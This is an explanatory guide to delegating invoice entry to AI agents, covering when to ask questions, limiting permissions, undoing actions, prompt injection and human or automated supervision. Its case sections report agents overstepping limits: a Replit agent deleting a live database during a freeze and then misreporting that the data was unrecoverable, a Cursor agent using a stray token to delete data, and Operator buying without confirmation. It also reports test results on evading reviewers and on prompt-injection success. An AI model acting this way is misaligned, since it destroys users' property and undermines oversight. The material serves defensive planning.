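Invoice 17 can serve as an example, with invented figures. The agent is 90% sure from the address that the sender is Hartmann GmbH, so p, the probability that it is wrong, is 0.1. A question takes five minutes of the worker's time, including getting back to other work, which costs €3. If the worker reviews all entries before any payment goes out, correcting a wrong supplier takes ten minutes, or €6. The expected loss from guessing is then €0.60, less than the cost of asking, so the agent should go ahead. If the payment goes out without review, recovering it might cost €300 in time and fees. The expected loss is then €30, so the agent should ask. Asking is worthwhile when the probability of error is above 50% with review, or above 1% without it.

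The loss also grows when one guess affects many entries. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the worker wants the invoice date recorded, not the arrival date. Correcting 40 dates at a minute each would cost €24, so the expected loss is €4.80 and asking is worthwhile, even though no single date matters much. Asking several questions together lowers c because it interrupts the worker only once.

When an instruction leaves something open, an agent can state an assumption and proceed, instead of asking or keeping quiet. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, distinguishes agents that do this from agents that ask and agents that show no sign of noticing the gap. Stating the assumption suits the reviewed case of invoice 17, because the worker then knows which entry to check.

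A question also has to be useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only if the answer is likely to reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve what it does next. If the worker doesn't know which Hartmann it is either, asking costs €3 and doesn't identify the right one. The quantity p is the hardest to obtain because it depends on the agent's estimate of its own error, and the reliability tests found that agents' confidence often distinguished poorly between failures and successes.

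### Whether agents ask at the right time

OSWorld 2.0 listed agents' guessing instead of asking among the main causes of failure, but Pu and colleagues also found a model that asked too much. They removed information from tasks, gave agents a way to question a simulated user, and compared five models from late 2025. On one of the three task collections, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On a collection of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 0%.

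Models solved more tasks when they could ask questions, but the gain was not proportional to the number of questions they asked. In the first collection, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved at least once in three runs rose from 47% to 78% when it could ask. GPT-5.2's share rose by about as much, from 42% to 74%, but it gained roughly half as much per question. A model that reviewed the transcripts judged that GPT-5.2 had asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked any.

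One sentence about the user considerably changed how often an agent asked questions. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they told it that the user was busy and that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 and kept about two thirds of the benefit, measured in checkpoints passed. A worker can apply this by saying in the instruction when an interruption is welcome.

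Newer models still have this problem. In the October tests by Huang and colleagues, agents asked questions in only about 9% to 11% of incomplete runs in three of the harnesses, and in 27% in the fourth, NullClaw. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. An office that changes harness may therefore find that its agent asks more or less often, even if the model stays the same.

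Researchers are training models to ask more selectively. CLARITI, the model in *Asking What Matters* (2026), matched GPT-5's results on incomplete programming tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. It did so by favouring questions that were relevant and that users could answer. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked questions about 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of cases across clear and vague instructions. Agents trained with other methods asked questions at similar rates but differed substantially in how well they judged whether to ask, so a high rate of questions doesn't show that an agent asks well.

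### What developers tell their models

In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to satisfy every plausible reading. It should ask for clarification as needed, and check with the person when it expects that they would not endorse the request on reflection. It should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has made.

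Under the new guidance on context, a model may use earlier conversations to work out what someone wants, but it should not generalize too far from them or override the details of the current request. This matters for repeated jobs. If the worker asked last month for Hartmann to be paid early, the agent should not start paying everyone early. The revision also lets users override the guidance on controlling side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change, so a user who carelessly writes "do whatever it takes" might remove some protection.

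In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) came close to the calculation above by telling the model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions as appropriate. Neither version gives a threshold, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) repeats this remark for companies that use them.

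Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the two because the constitution emphasizes character and virtue over rules of action. This leaves more to the model's judgement, which makes Claude's treatment of an ambiguous invoice harder to predict from the document. With either company's agent, the office learns more by putting a few ambiguous invoices in the practice folder than by reading the company's document.

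### A fuller instruction for the invoices

The worker can settle most of the open points in advance. The following version replaces the original sentence (the details are invented):

> Enter the 40 invoices in the folder "November" as new bills and prepare a draft payment for each. Use the invoice date and due date printed on the invoice. If there is no due date, use 30 days. Work only with the files in this folder. Do not change existing bills, supplier records or bank details, and do not send or schedule any payment. Leave out credit notes, disputed invoices, invoices already in the program, and invoices from suppliers we don't have on file. If two suppliers could match, compare the tax numbers. If that doesn't settle it, leave the invoice out. List everything you leave out, with the amount and the reason. Stop and ask me if a bank account on an invoice differs from our records, if you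 have left out more than five invoices, or if you can't tell whether a bill was saved. You are finished when every file is either a new bill with a draft payment or on the list. The bills and the list together must come to €61,480.00, the total in our register of incoming invoices.

The first paragraph settles preferences and the second sets limits of authority. For the missing fact about Hartmann, the worker names a place to look and a fallback. The list of omitted invoices gives the worker a batch of questions to answer in one sitting. The stopping conditions cover cases where continuing could be expensive. For example, a changed bank account may be a sign of fraud, and the agent could create a duplicate by repeating a save.

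The total has to come from outside the run. If the agent misreads €1,890 as €1,980 and then adds up its own readings, the bills will match its total and the error will stay hidden. Comparing the bills with the register would reveal the €90 difference, but not a bill entered under the wrong Hartmann, because the amount would still be right.

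## Limiting what the agent can reach and change

The fuller instruction forbids the agent to send or schedule any payment, but the model still has to interpret that sentence and follow it through several hundred actions. If the agent works from an account without permission to send payments, the accounting program will block any attempt to send one, whatever the model does. The worker sets limits like this before the run, starting with the channel through which the agent acts, because the channel affects which other limits are possible.

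### Screen, commands or API

*AXIS* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two agents on 50 tasks in Microsoft Word. One worked mainly through the screen, while the other used Word's API and clicked only where no suitable function existed. The API-first agent completed 84% of the tasks in an average of 30 seconds, while the screen agent completed 52% in 60 seconds and cost twice as much. The API helps because a single request can replace several clicks. Inserting a small table, for example, takes three clicks through the menus, and the model has to choose each one separately.

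Models have since become much better at using a screen. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave agents 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. Every agent had the same goals, starting files and final checks. Some agents could only click and type, while others could only use a prepared set of commands for each program and could not work on the underlying files directly. The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed every check on 59.1% of tasks. The best command agent passed on 48.2%, even though it used a stronger model, GPT-5.5. The command agent was faster, taking about three minutes per task compared with almost eight for the screen agent.

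Most of the command agent's deficit came from missing commands. The original command sets could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. After the researchers filled the gaps, the success rate rose to 69.3%. This figure is an upper bound because they used the tests' own checks to identify the gaps. In 61% of the failed screen-agent runs that the researchers examined, the agent got the sequence of steps wrong, for example by skipping a confirmation. In the rest, it could not find the right control.

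Defaults were another problem for command agents. A program's window often fills in names and identifiers that an agent using commands has to supply itself. In the invoice job, the entry form might copy the tax code and payment terms from the supplier's record. An API request that omits them might create a bill without either.

*OpenComputer* (2026), the collection from which Zhou and colleagues started, found the same trade-off on 343 tasks. Two screen agents succeeded in 75.2% and 73.0% of cases, averaging 288 and 622 seconds, while a command agent succeeded in 67.2% and averaged 141 seconds. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) compared the same model using a screen and using an API. The scores differed by at most four points, with the screen ahead in two of four comparisons. The tasks involved moving through virtual rooms and marking objects in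 videos, so the result may not carry over to accounting. Still, success rates are no longer a strong reason to prefer one channel, so an office can give more weight to what each channel exposes.

| | Screen | Commands | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The agent may misread or misclick, but the form's checks apply | Exact, but a mistake in a script affects every file | Exact, with only the checks that the maker built in |
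| Speed | Slow | Fast | Fast |
| Width of access | Every window that the logged-in user can open | Every file and program that the computer account can reach, including stored passwords | Whatever the access token permits, from one function to the whole account |
| What the application records | An entry by the logged-in user | Possibly nothing, if a script edits the data directly | A request made with a particular token, if the maker logs requests |

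Each command returns a code for success or failure, which gives the agent clear feedback. But *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) rates commands as far more consequential than actions on a screen, and harder to reverse. *ClawGUI* (2026) says that users can't observe commands or intervene in them. Its own agent uses the screen when a program doesn't support commands. For the invoices, an API with a narrowly restricted token is the best choice if the accounting program offers one. Otherwise, the screen is safer than a script that writes directly into the program's data, because the form still checks each entry and the program still records it.

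### What the agent's account permits

An agent that uses the worker's login can do everything the worker can, including tasks unrelated to invoices. A separate account can be limited to the rights this job needs, which are to read supplier records, create bills and draft payments. The agent does not need to change bank details, delete anything or release a payment. A separate account also keeps the agent's entries distinguishable from the worker's in the program's log.

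The same applies to access tokens, the long passwords that programs use to log in to an API. Railway, a company that hosts databases and other software, issues tokens with different levels of access, as its employee Abdelwahab describes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. An account token gives access to everything the customer has, a workspace token to one team's area, and a project token to a single project. A customer can also grant an outside program specific permissions. Broad tokens are tempting because they work for every job.

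Some parts of a job need only read access. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides long tasks among three roles, each with its own permissions. A manager plans the work but has no access to the computer. An executor makes the changes, using only the tools for its assigned channel. An auditor inspects the result but may not alter it. If the auditor does alter it, the harness does not accept its report as evidence that the task is complete. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 34.3% of a subset of OSWorld 2.0 tasks with this arrangement and 20.0% without it. The researchers attribute the gain to better tracking of the task's progress, but the result at least shows that agents can work well under such restrictions.

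Spending limits are less precise. A €5,000 cap on each payment from the agent's account would stop an agent that misread €1,890 as €18,900, but it would let €1,890 go to the wrong Hartmann. A list of approved recipients would not prevent that mistake either, because both Hartmanns would be on it. The worker asked only for drafts, so the agent's spending limit for this job should be zero.

A sandbox is a computer, usually a virtual one, that contains only what the job needs. The agent gets a copy of the November folder and no saved passwords, mailboxes or other files. An agent with broad rights can do little harm inside a sandbox, and Ma and colleagues ran some tests with full administrator rights in a virtual machine. But a sandbox does not protect the systems that the agent can log in to from inside it. If the agent enters a wrong bill in the live accounting program, the bill goes into the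 real ledger, so the ledger's protection depends on the rights of the agent's account.

### What the office can undo

An agent can also make mistakes within its rights, such as entering the wrong due date, so it matters whether the office can undo them. There are four common ways to do this:

- **Drafts** have no effect until someone confirms them, so the office can simply delete them.
- **Staged changes** are edits that a program collects and applies together after someone has reviewed them. Railway's dashboard handles changes to hosted software this way.
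- **Snapshots** store the state of a whole system at one moment. Those in Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* cover a project's files, its connected databases and the conversation with the agent.
- **Compensating actions** leave the original action in place and offset it with another. A bookkeeper does this by cancelling a posted bill with a reversing entry.

A snapshot can restore only what it contains. Suppose the office takes a snapshot of the accounting program at nine. At ten the agent pays an invoice from Hartmann and emails the company to announce the payment, and at eleven the office restores the snapshot because of another error. The email is still in Hartmann's mailbox, on a computer that the office doesn't control, and the restored program may have no trace of it. The payment is a bigger problem, because the ledger now lists the invoice as unpaid although the bank has paid it,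 and the next payment run may pay it again. Restoring the snapshot also removes any correct entries that colleagues made after nine.

| Step in the invoice job | Class | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Save a bill as a draft | Reversible | Delete the draft |
| Prepare a draft payment | Reversible | Delete the draft |
| Post a bill to the ledger | Reversible at a cost | Enter a reversal and a new bill, and correct any tax return that included the old one |
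| Change a supplier's bank details | Reversible at a cost | Put the old details back and check every payment made since |
| Schedule a payment | Reversible until the bank's cut-off time | Cancel it at the bank |
| Send a payment | Irreversible | Ask the recipient or the bank to return the money, which may fail |
| Email a supplier | Irreversible | Send a correction |

The same action can be reversible through one interface and irreversible through another. Until April 2026, a customer who deleted a storage volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through Railway's API took effect immediately.

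### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a platform for building software from written requests, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. SaaStr reported that the database held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles, and Fortune (2025) gives similar numbers. SaaStr had declared a freeze on changes and given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. It then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable, and SaaStr restored it with Replit's rollback function.

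SaaStr thinks the biggest cause was that the app used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realized. A separate development database would have contained the damage, and Replit announced that it would separate the two within 72 hours. SaaStr also points out that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only an instruction.

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is unusually well documented because both the customer and the hosting company, Railway, described it. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, wrote the first account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, it ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It found an access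 token in an unrelated file and sent one deletion request to Railway's API. The request took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live database and its backups. The agent had instructions not to take destructive actions unless asked.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete databases. He says Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Early news reports based on Crane's post, such as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describe three months of reservations as lost, but Railway later recovered all the data.

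Any of several limits would have contained this error. The request would have failed if the token had been valid only for web addresses. The agent would not have found the token if it had run in a sandbox without the unrelated file. The deletion would have been harmless if the 48-hour undo period had covered the API, as it does now that Railway has extended it. Before the recovery, Crane restored a three-month-old backup and ran into the same problem as the office that restores its ledger after a payment. His newer customers were missing from the database, but Stripe, which handled their payments, was still billing them.

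In the third case, from February 2026, alexeyondata overruled Claude Code's advice to keep two projects on separate infrastructure and combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month (*How I Dropped Our Production Database*). The agent managed the servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes infrastructure according to a stored list. While removing some duplicates, the agent loaded an old list that included the live system of an online course platform, then had Terraform delete everything on that list. The database and its automatic snapshots disappeared. Amazon, which hosted the system, found another copy of the database and restored it after 24 hours.

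The author accepts the blame and now runs every destructive command personally. The new set-up also has deletion protection and backups that Terraform doesn't control, and it restores a copy of the database every night to check that restoring works. An office can likewise keep at least one backup that the agent's account cannot delete.

These cases don't show how common such errors are, since people are more likely to write about a deleted database than about a week without problems. All three involved programming agents with far more access than an agent needs to enter bills, and models have improved since. But the limits that would have helped don't depend on the model.

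### Prompt injection

An agent can also do harm because someone else manipulates it. Suppose an invoice contains text meant as an instruction to any AI system that reads it. A worker entering the invoice might find the text odd, but would carry on. A fraudulent invoice can deceive a person too, but only by persuading them to act. An agent receives the worker's instruction and the invoice's text through the same input, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions from its user. If it gets this wrong, the sender of the invoice can direct the agent to use whatever permissions the office has given it. This is called prompt injection, and Anthropic warns that anything a browser agent reads can carry it.

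Developers measure how often such attacks succeed. The following figures come from different tests, so readers can compare them within a test but not between companies.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, up to 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's attacks through outside content | 3.77% |
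| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's attacks through outside content | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, no safeguards | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, with safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The success of attacks on Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting and the attacker's persistence, according to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February report on the model. In a restricted programming environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts. In screen control, the safeguards of the time lowered the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 79% after eight attempts rather than 200, so the model must have consistently resisted some attacks and been weak against others.

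Newer models are much harder to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. An agent that attackers target often is still at risk. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds would have fallen from 98% to 19%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these rates describe attacks in a test environment, not the probability of a real breach. Most invoices contain no attack, but a real attacker might find a method that the tests don't include.

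Opus 5's 0% result relied on safeguards called Auto Mode, which is available in Claude Cowork. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, one part scans incoming content for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and another blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out, so an attacker has to get past both. The test had 129 scenarios. By the rule used earlier for trial runs, zero failures in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 2.3%. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI said last December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

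An office should therefore assume that an attack will occasionally succeed, and limit the damage it can do. If the agent can't release payments or change bank details, a malicious invoice can at worst lead to a wrong draft, wrong bills or a misleading final report. An attacker can steal data through the agent only if it can both read something confidential and send it somewhere. An agent that enters invoices doesn't need to send email or visit any website other than the accounting program, and without those abilities it has few ways to pass on the firm's price lists. The worker could also have the agent process invoices from unknown senders in a separate run with fewer permissions.

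### When a restriction blocks the task

The PocketOS deletion happened without an attacker, when the agent met an obstacle and used access that nobody had meant it to have. OpenAI tests for this tendency with cybersecurity tasks that are very hard or impossible to complete within the permitted scope. It designed the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without OpenAI's usual product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

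In a related test, OpenAI had an automatic reviewer refuse an action that the agent needed for its task. Astra never tried to get around the refusal, even when the reviewer was easy to evade and the task was otherwise impossible. Sol tried in 0.29% of cases, far below 48%, so an agent's behaviour in one kind of test is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

The 0% result is strong evidence of improvement in the tested situation, but weaker evidence of how an agent would behave in an accounting program. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI clarified in the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also advises reading the results together with its findings on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested.

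Other results for Astra are less encouraging. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a much smaller improvement than the drop from 48% to zero. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement left out some outside evaluations described in the system card. In these simulations, Astra created fake identities and tried to attack maintainers of open-source software.

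External limits helped both models, but helped the weaker one more. In OpenAI's test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the automatic reviewer cut Sol's failure rate from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. An office that switches to a cheaper or older model should therefore be more careful with permissions.

The worker can also say in the instruction what the agent should do when a restriction blocks a step: "If you lack permission for a step, leave it undone and add it to the list." The worker can easily test whether the agent obeys by using the practice folder. The worker removes a permission the job needs, such as creating draft payments, and leaves a dummy password for a more powerful account in a nearby file. A good agent will enter the bills and report that it could not prepare the payments. If the agent uses the password, the office should not give it access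 to the real ledger.

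## Supervising the agent while it works

An agent that stays within its permissions can still draft a payment to the wrong payee named Hartmann. A worker who notices this during the run can stop the agent before the mistake spreads. But supervising the agent takes attention, which is most of what the worker hoped to save by using it.

Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research, combines the main forms of live supervision in one window, with the conversation with the agent on one side and the browser it controls on the other (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). Supervision is less consistent in practice. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about their programming agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent,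 monitoring it, and reviewing the result. Some developers spent a long time on the limits, others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over the agent either way. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and most delegated small tasks.

### Reviewing the plan

Magentic-UI first asks about anything unclear in the request, then writes its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and the agent doesn't start the task until the user accepts the plan.

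A worker who reads the agent's plan before it starts can catch a wrong approach and correct it by editing a sentence. If the plan for the invoices includes "match each invoice to a supplier by name", the worker can change "name" to "tax number" before the agent has matched any. Reading a plan takes little time, since the median plan had two steps in three of Magentic-UI's four tests.

But a user can't tell from a plan that the agent will misread invoice 23, and the agent may not follow the plan. In a study of 12 Magentic-UI users, many thought the agent kept to the plan, but three found it ignored their changes. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often took a good plan as evidence of good work and checked the plan instead of what the agent had done. They also struggled to judge how much detail an agent needed and to express a complicated goal in the few seconds they spent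 on a prompt.

### Approving single actions

Magentic-UI sorts the agent's actions into three types by whether they can be irreversible. Scrolling never is, so it needs no approval. Uploading a file always counts as irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Clicking a button might open a menu or submit an order, so a separate language model decides whether to ask the user.

Requiring approval can stop a mistake before it has any effect. Users in the study wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half of them thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four users wanted to be able to correct an action as well as approve or reject it.

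Requiring approval protects users only if the agent asks for it. When OpenAI announced its Operator agent in January 2025, it said, as quoted by Futurism, that the agent should ask before any significant action, "such as submitting an order or sending an email". Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post then had it look for cheap eggs. He gave it his logins for grocery delivery services, without considering that his credit cards were stored there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler allowed it to add more eggs to see the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler left his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase that Operator had made without asking.

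The order cost $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake, that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and that it would make the requirements stricter. Fowler had relied on a safeguard that could fail without his knowing. Removing the stored cards would have prevented the purchase whether or not Operator asked for confirmation. The alert he received came from the card company and didn't depend on the agent reporting the purchase.

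Approvals can also fail because there are too many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of permission requests, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users approve without reading. The higher rejection rate for plans, 39%, doesn't prove it either, since people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

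In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who click quickly see more requests and so make up a larger share of those still responding late in a session. But even early in a session, about five out of six testers approved the command. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests, can therefore explain only part of the problem,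 so rest breaks alone would not solve it.

### Watching, interrupting and taking over

While Magentic-UI works, the user can watch the browser, pause the agent, or take control by clicking in the page. The user then tells the agent what has changed and lets it continue. This is useful for problems the user can see, such as an agent stuck on a page or searching the wrong site, and for steps a person should do, such as entering a card number.

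Constant watching would take up most of the time that the agent saves. One Magentic-UI user said that it "defeats the whole purpose". Users who looked away and came back to the long running log had trouble catching up. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that these users missed small but consequential errors.

The developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Magentic-UI's results on a web-browsing test offer some support for this: successful runs took a median of 114 seconds, and unsuccessful ones took 237. But an agent that confidently picks the wrong Hartmann may take no longer than one that picks the right one.

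Some developers who noticed a problem found that correcting the agent partway through did not fix it, so they stopped the agent, rewrote the prompt and started again. In the invoice example, restarting could duplicate bills already saved. The fuller instruction reduces this risk by telling the agent to skip invoices already in the program.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9% of turns. A turn is a stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

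Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise the agent rather than give up supervising it. This is plausible, especially since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and interrupting more often doesn't show that they stop the agent at the right moments. Anthropic also warns that the pattern may not hold in fields such as finance, where checking the work takes more effort than testing a program.

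On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Magentic-UI's developers tested the value of user involvement with a simulated user who had extra information about each task. The success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. This increase overstates the value of the agent's questions, because the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

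### Screening by a second model

A second language model can check the agent's actions in place of the user, as in Anthropic's auto mode, mentioned earlier as a defence against prompt injection. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Actions that only read files, and edits within the project folder, go through without screening. For other actions, the second model sees the user's messages and the proposed action. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain injected instructions. A quick filter, set to block when in doubt, passes most actions, and a slower check reviews only the ones the filter flags. When the screening blocks an action, the agent looks for a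 safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In Anthropic's first tests, the complete screen blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses examined, the screen had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a set of code changes as permission to overwrite their history.

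In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers approved 800 of those 937, and they stopped only six of the commands that auto mode let through. Also requiring a person to approve every action would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, leaving 110 dangerous commands unblocked.

Real use provides weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

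Screening requires no attention from the worker, and it would probably stop an agent from sending the firm's supplier list to a stranger. It is unlikely to catch a bill entered for the wrong Hartmann, because the worker did ask the agent to enter a bill and a screen built like this one can't read the invoice. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

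### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging a rapid stream of actions, most of which are fine. They get used to approving quickly, lose track of what the agent is doing, and get less practice at the work itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs a person.

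Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, because models may learn to write confident, simple plans that tired people accept. They also argue that the way people adapted to search engines may not carry over to agents, since a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize.

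The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention, but a decline within one session doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence of lasting loss comes mostly from users' own accounts and from studies of other kinds of automation and AI, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They describe the training effect only as potential.

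The opposing view is that people supervise agents better when they approve fewer actions. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people mainly need to be able to step in when it matters. It estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. If agents asked for approval only before those actions, they would make over 99% fewer requests than if they asked before every action.

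Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They recommend saving approvals for decisions that need human judgement and letting reviewers approve or reject related actions as a batch. But they don't think this is enough, because reviewers also have to stay competent. They suggest that reviewers regularly do the work without AI, take breaks, and face occasional planted errors to check that they are still paying attention.

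### Forty approvals or one review

Suppose the agent in the invoice job asks for approval before saving each of the 40 bills, and the worker skims each request for five seconds. The approvals take just over three minutes in total. The worker could instead let the agent finish, then spend ten minutes checking the supplier, amount and bank account on each draft payment against the invoice before releasing the payments.

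Suppose also that, as in the earlier examples, the agent gets 2% of the bills wrong and the worker's time costs €0.60 a minute. Each error would cost €300 if the payment went out, so the average of 0.8 errors per batch means an expected loss of €240 if none are caught. Anthropic's figure of 13.6% can stand in for the share of errors caught by skimming, though a wrong supplier is probably harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. The other figures, including the 60% for the batch review, are invented.

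| | Errors caught | Loss avoided | Cost of time | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 skimmed approvals | 13.6% | €33 | €2 | €31 |
| One ten-minute review | 60% | €144 | €6 | €138 |

The batch review would do better even if it caught only about 16% of the errors. The comparison also understates the time that skimmed approvals take, because it assumes that the worker is waiting at the screen for each one. If every request interrupts other work and takes five minutes, as in the earlier example of a question about invoice 17, the 40 approvals take 200 minutes, compared with 120 minutes for entering the invoices by hand.

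The batch review does better because the worker can see the evidence for each payment and compare the total with the office's register. It is possible only because the payments remain drafts until the review. But individual approvals come earlier, so a worker who notices a misread date on the third bill can stop the agent before it enters the remaining 37.

Mitchell and colleagues' concern also applies to the batch review. After ten clean batches, the worker may release the eleventh without looking. A worker who no longer enters invoices may also forget which Hartmann supplies what. The office could have the worker enter a few invoices by hand each month. A colleague could also occasionally put a wrong amount in a draft batch to see whether the worker finds it, and remove it before release if the worker misses it.

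### Good work without permission

Approvals catch errors, but people also want a say in actions that an agent performs well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rate each one on scales from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.10 for the task in which the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, and at least 3.80 for each of the others. The wish to approve actions beforehand averaged 4.65 for the email task and no more than 2.85 for the others.

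All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the main risk, although most thought the email was adequate or good. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without specific authorization. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused for a review. A person who tells an agent to send something may therefore not have given up the right to see it first.

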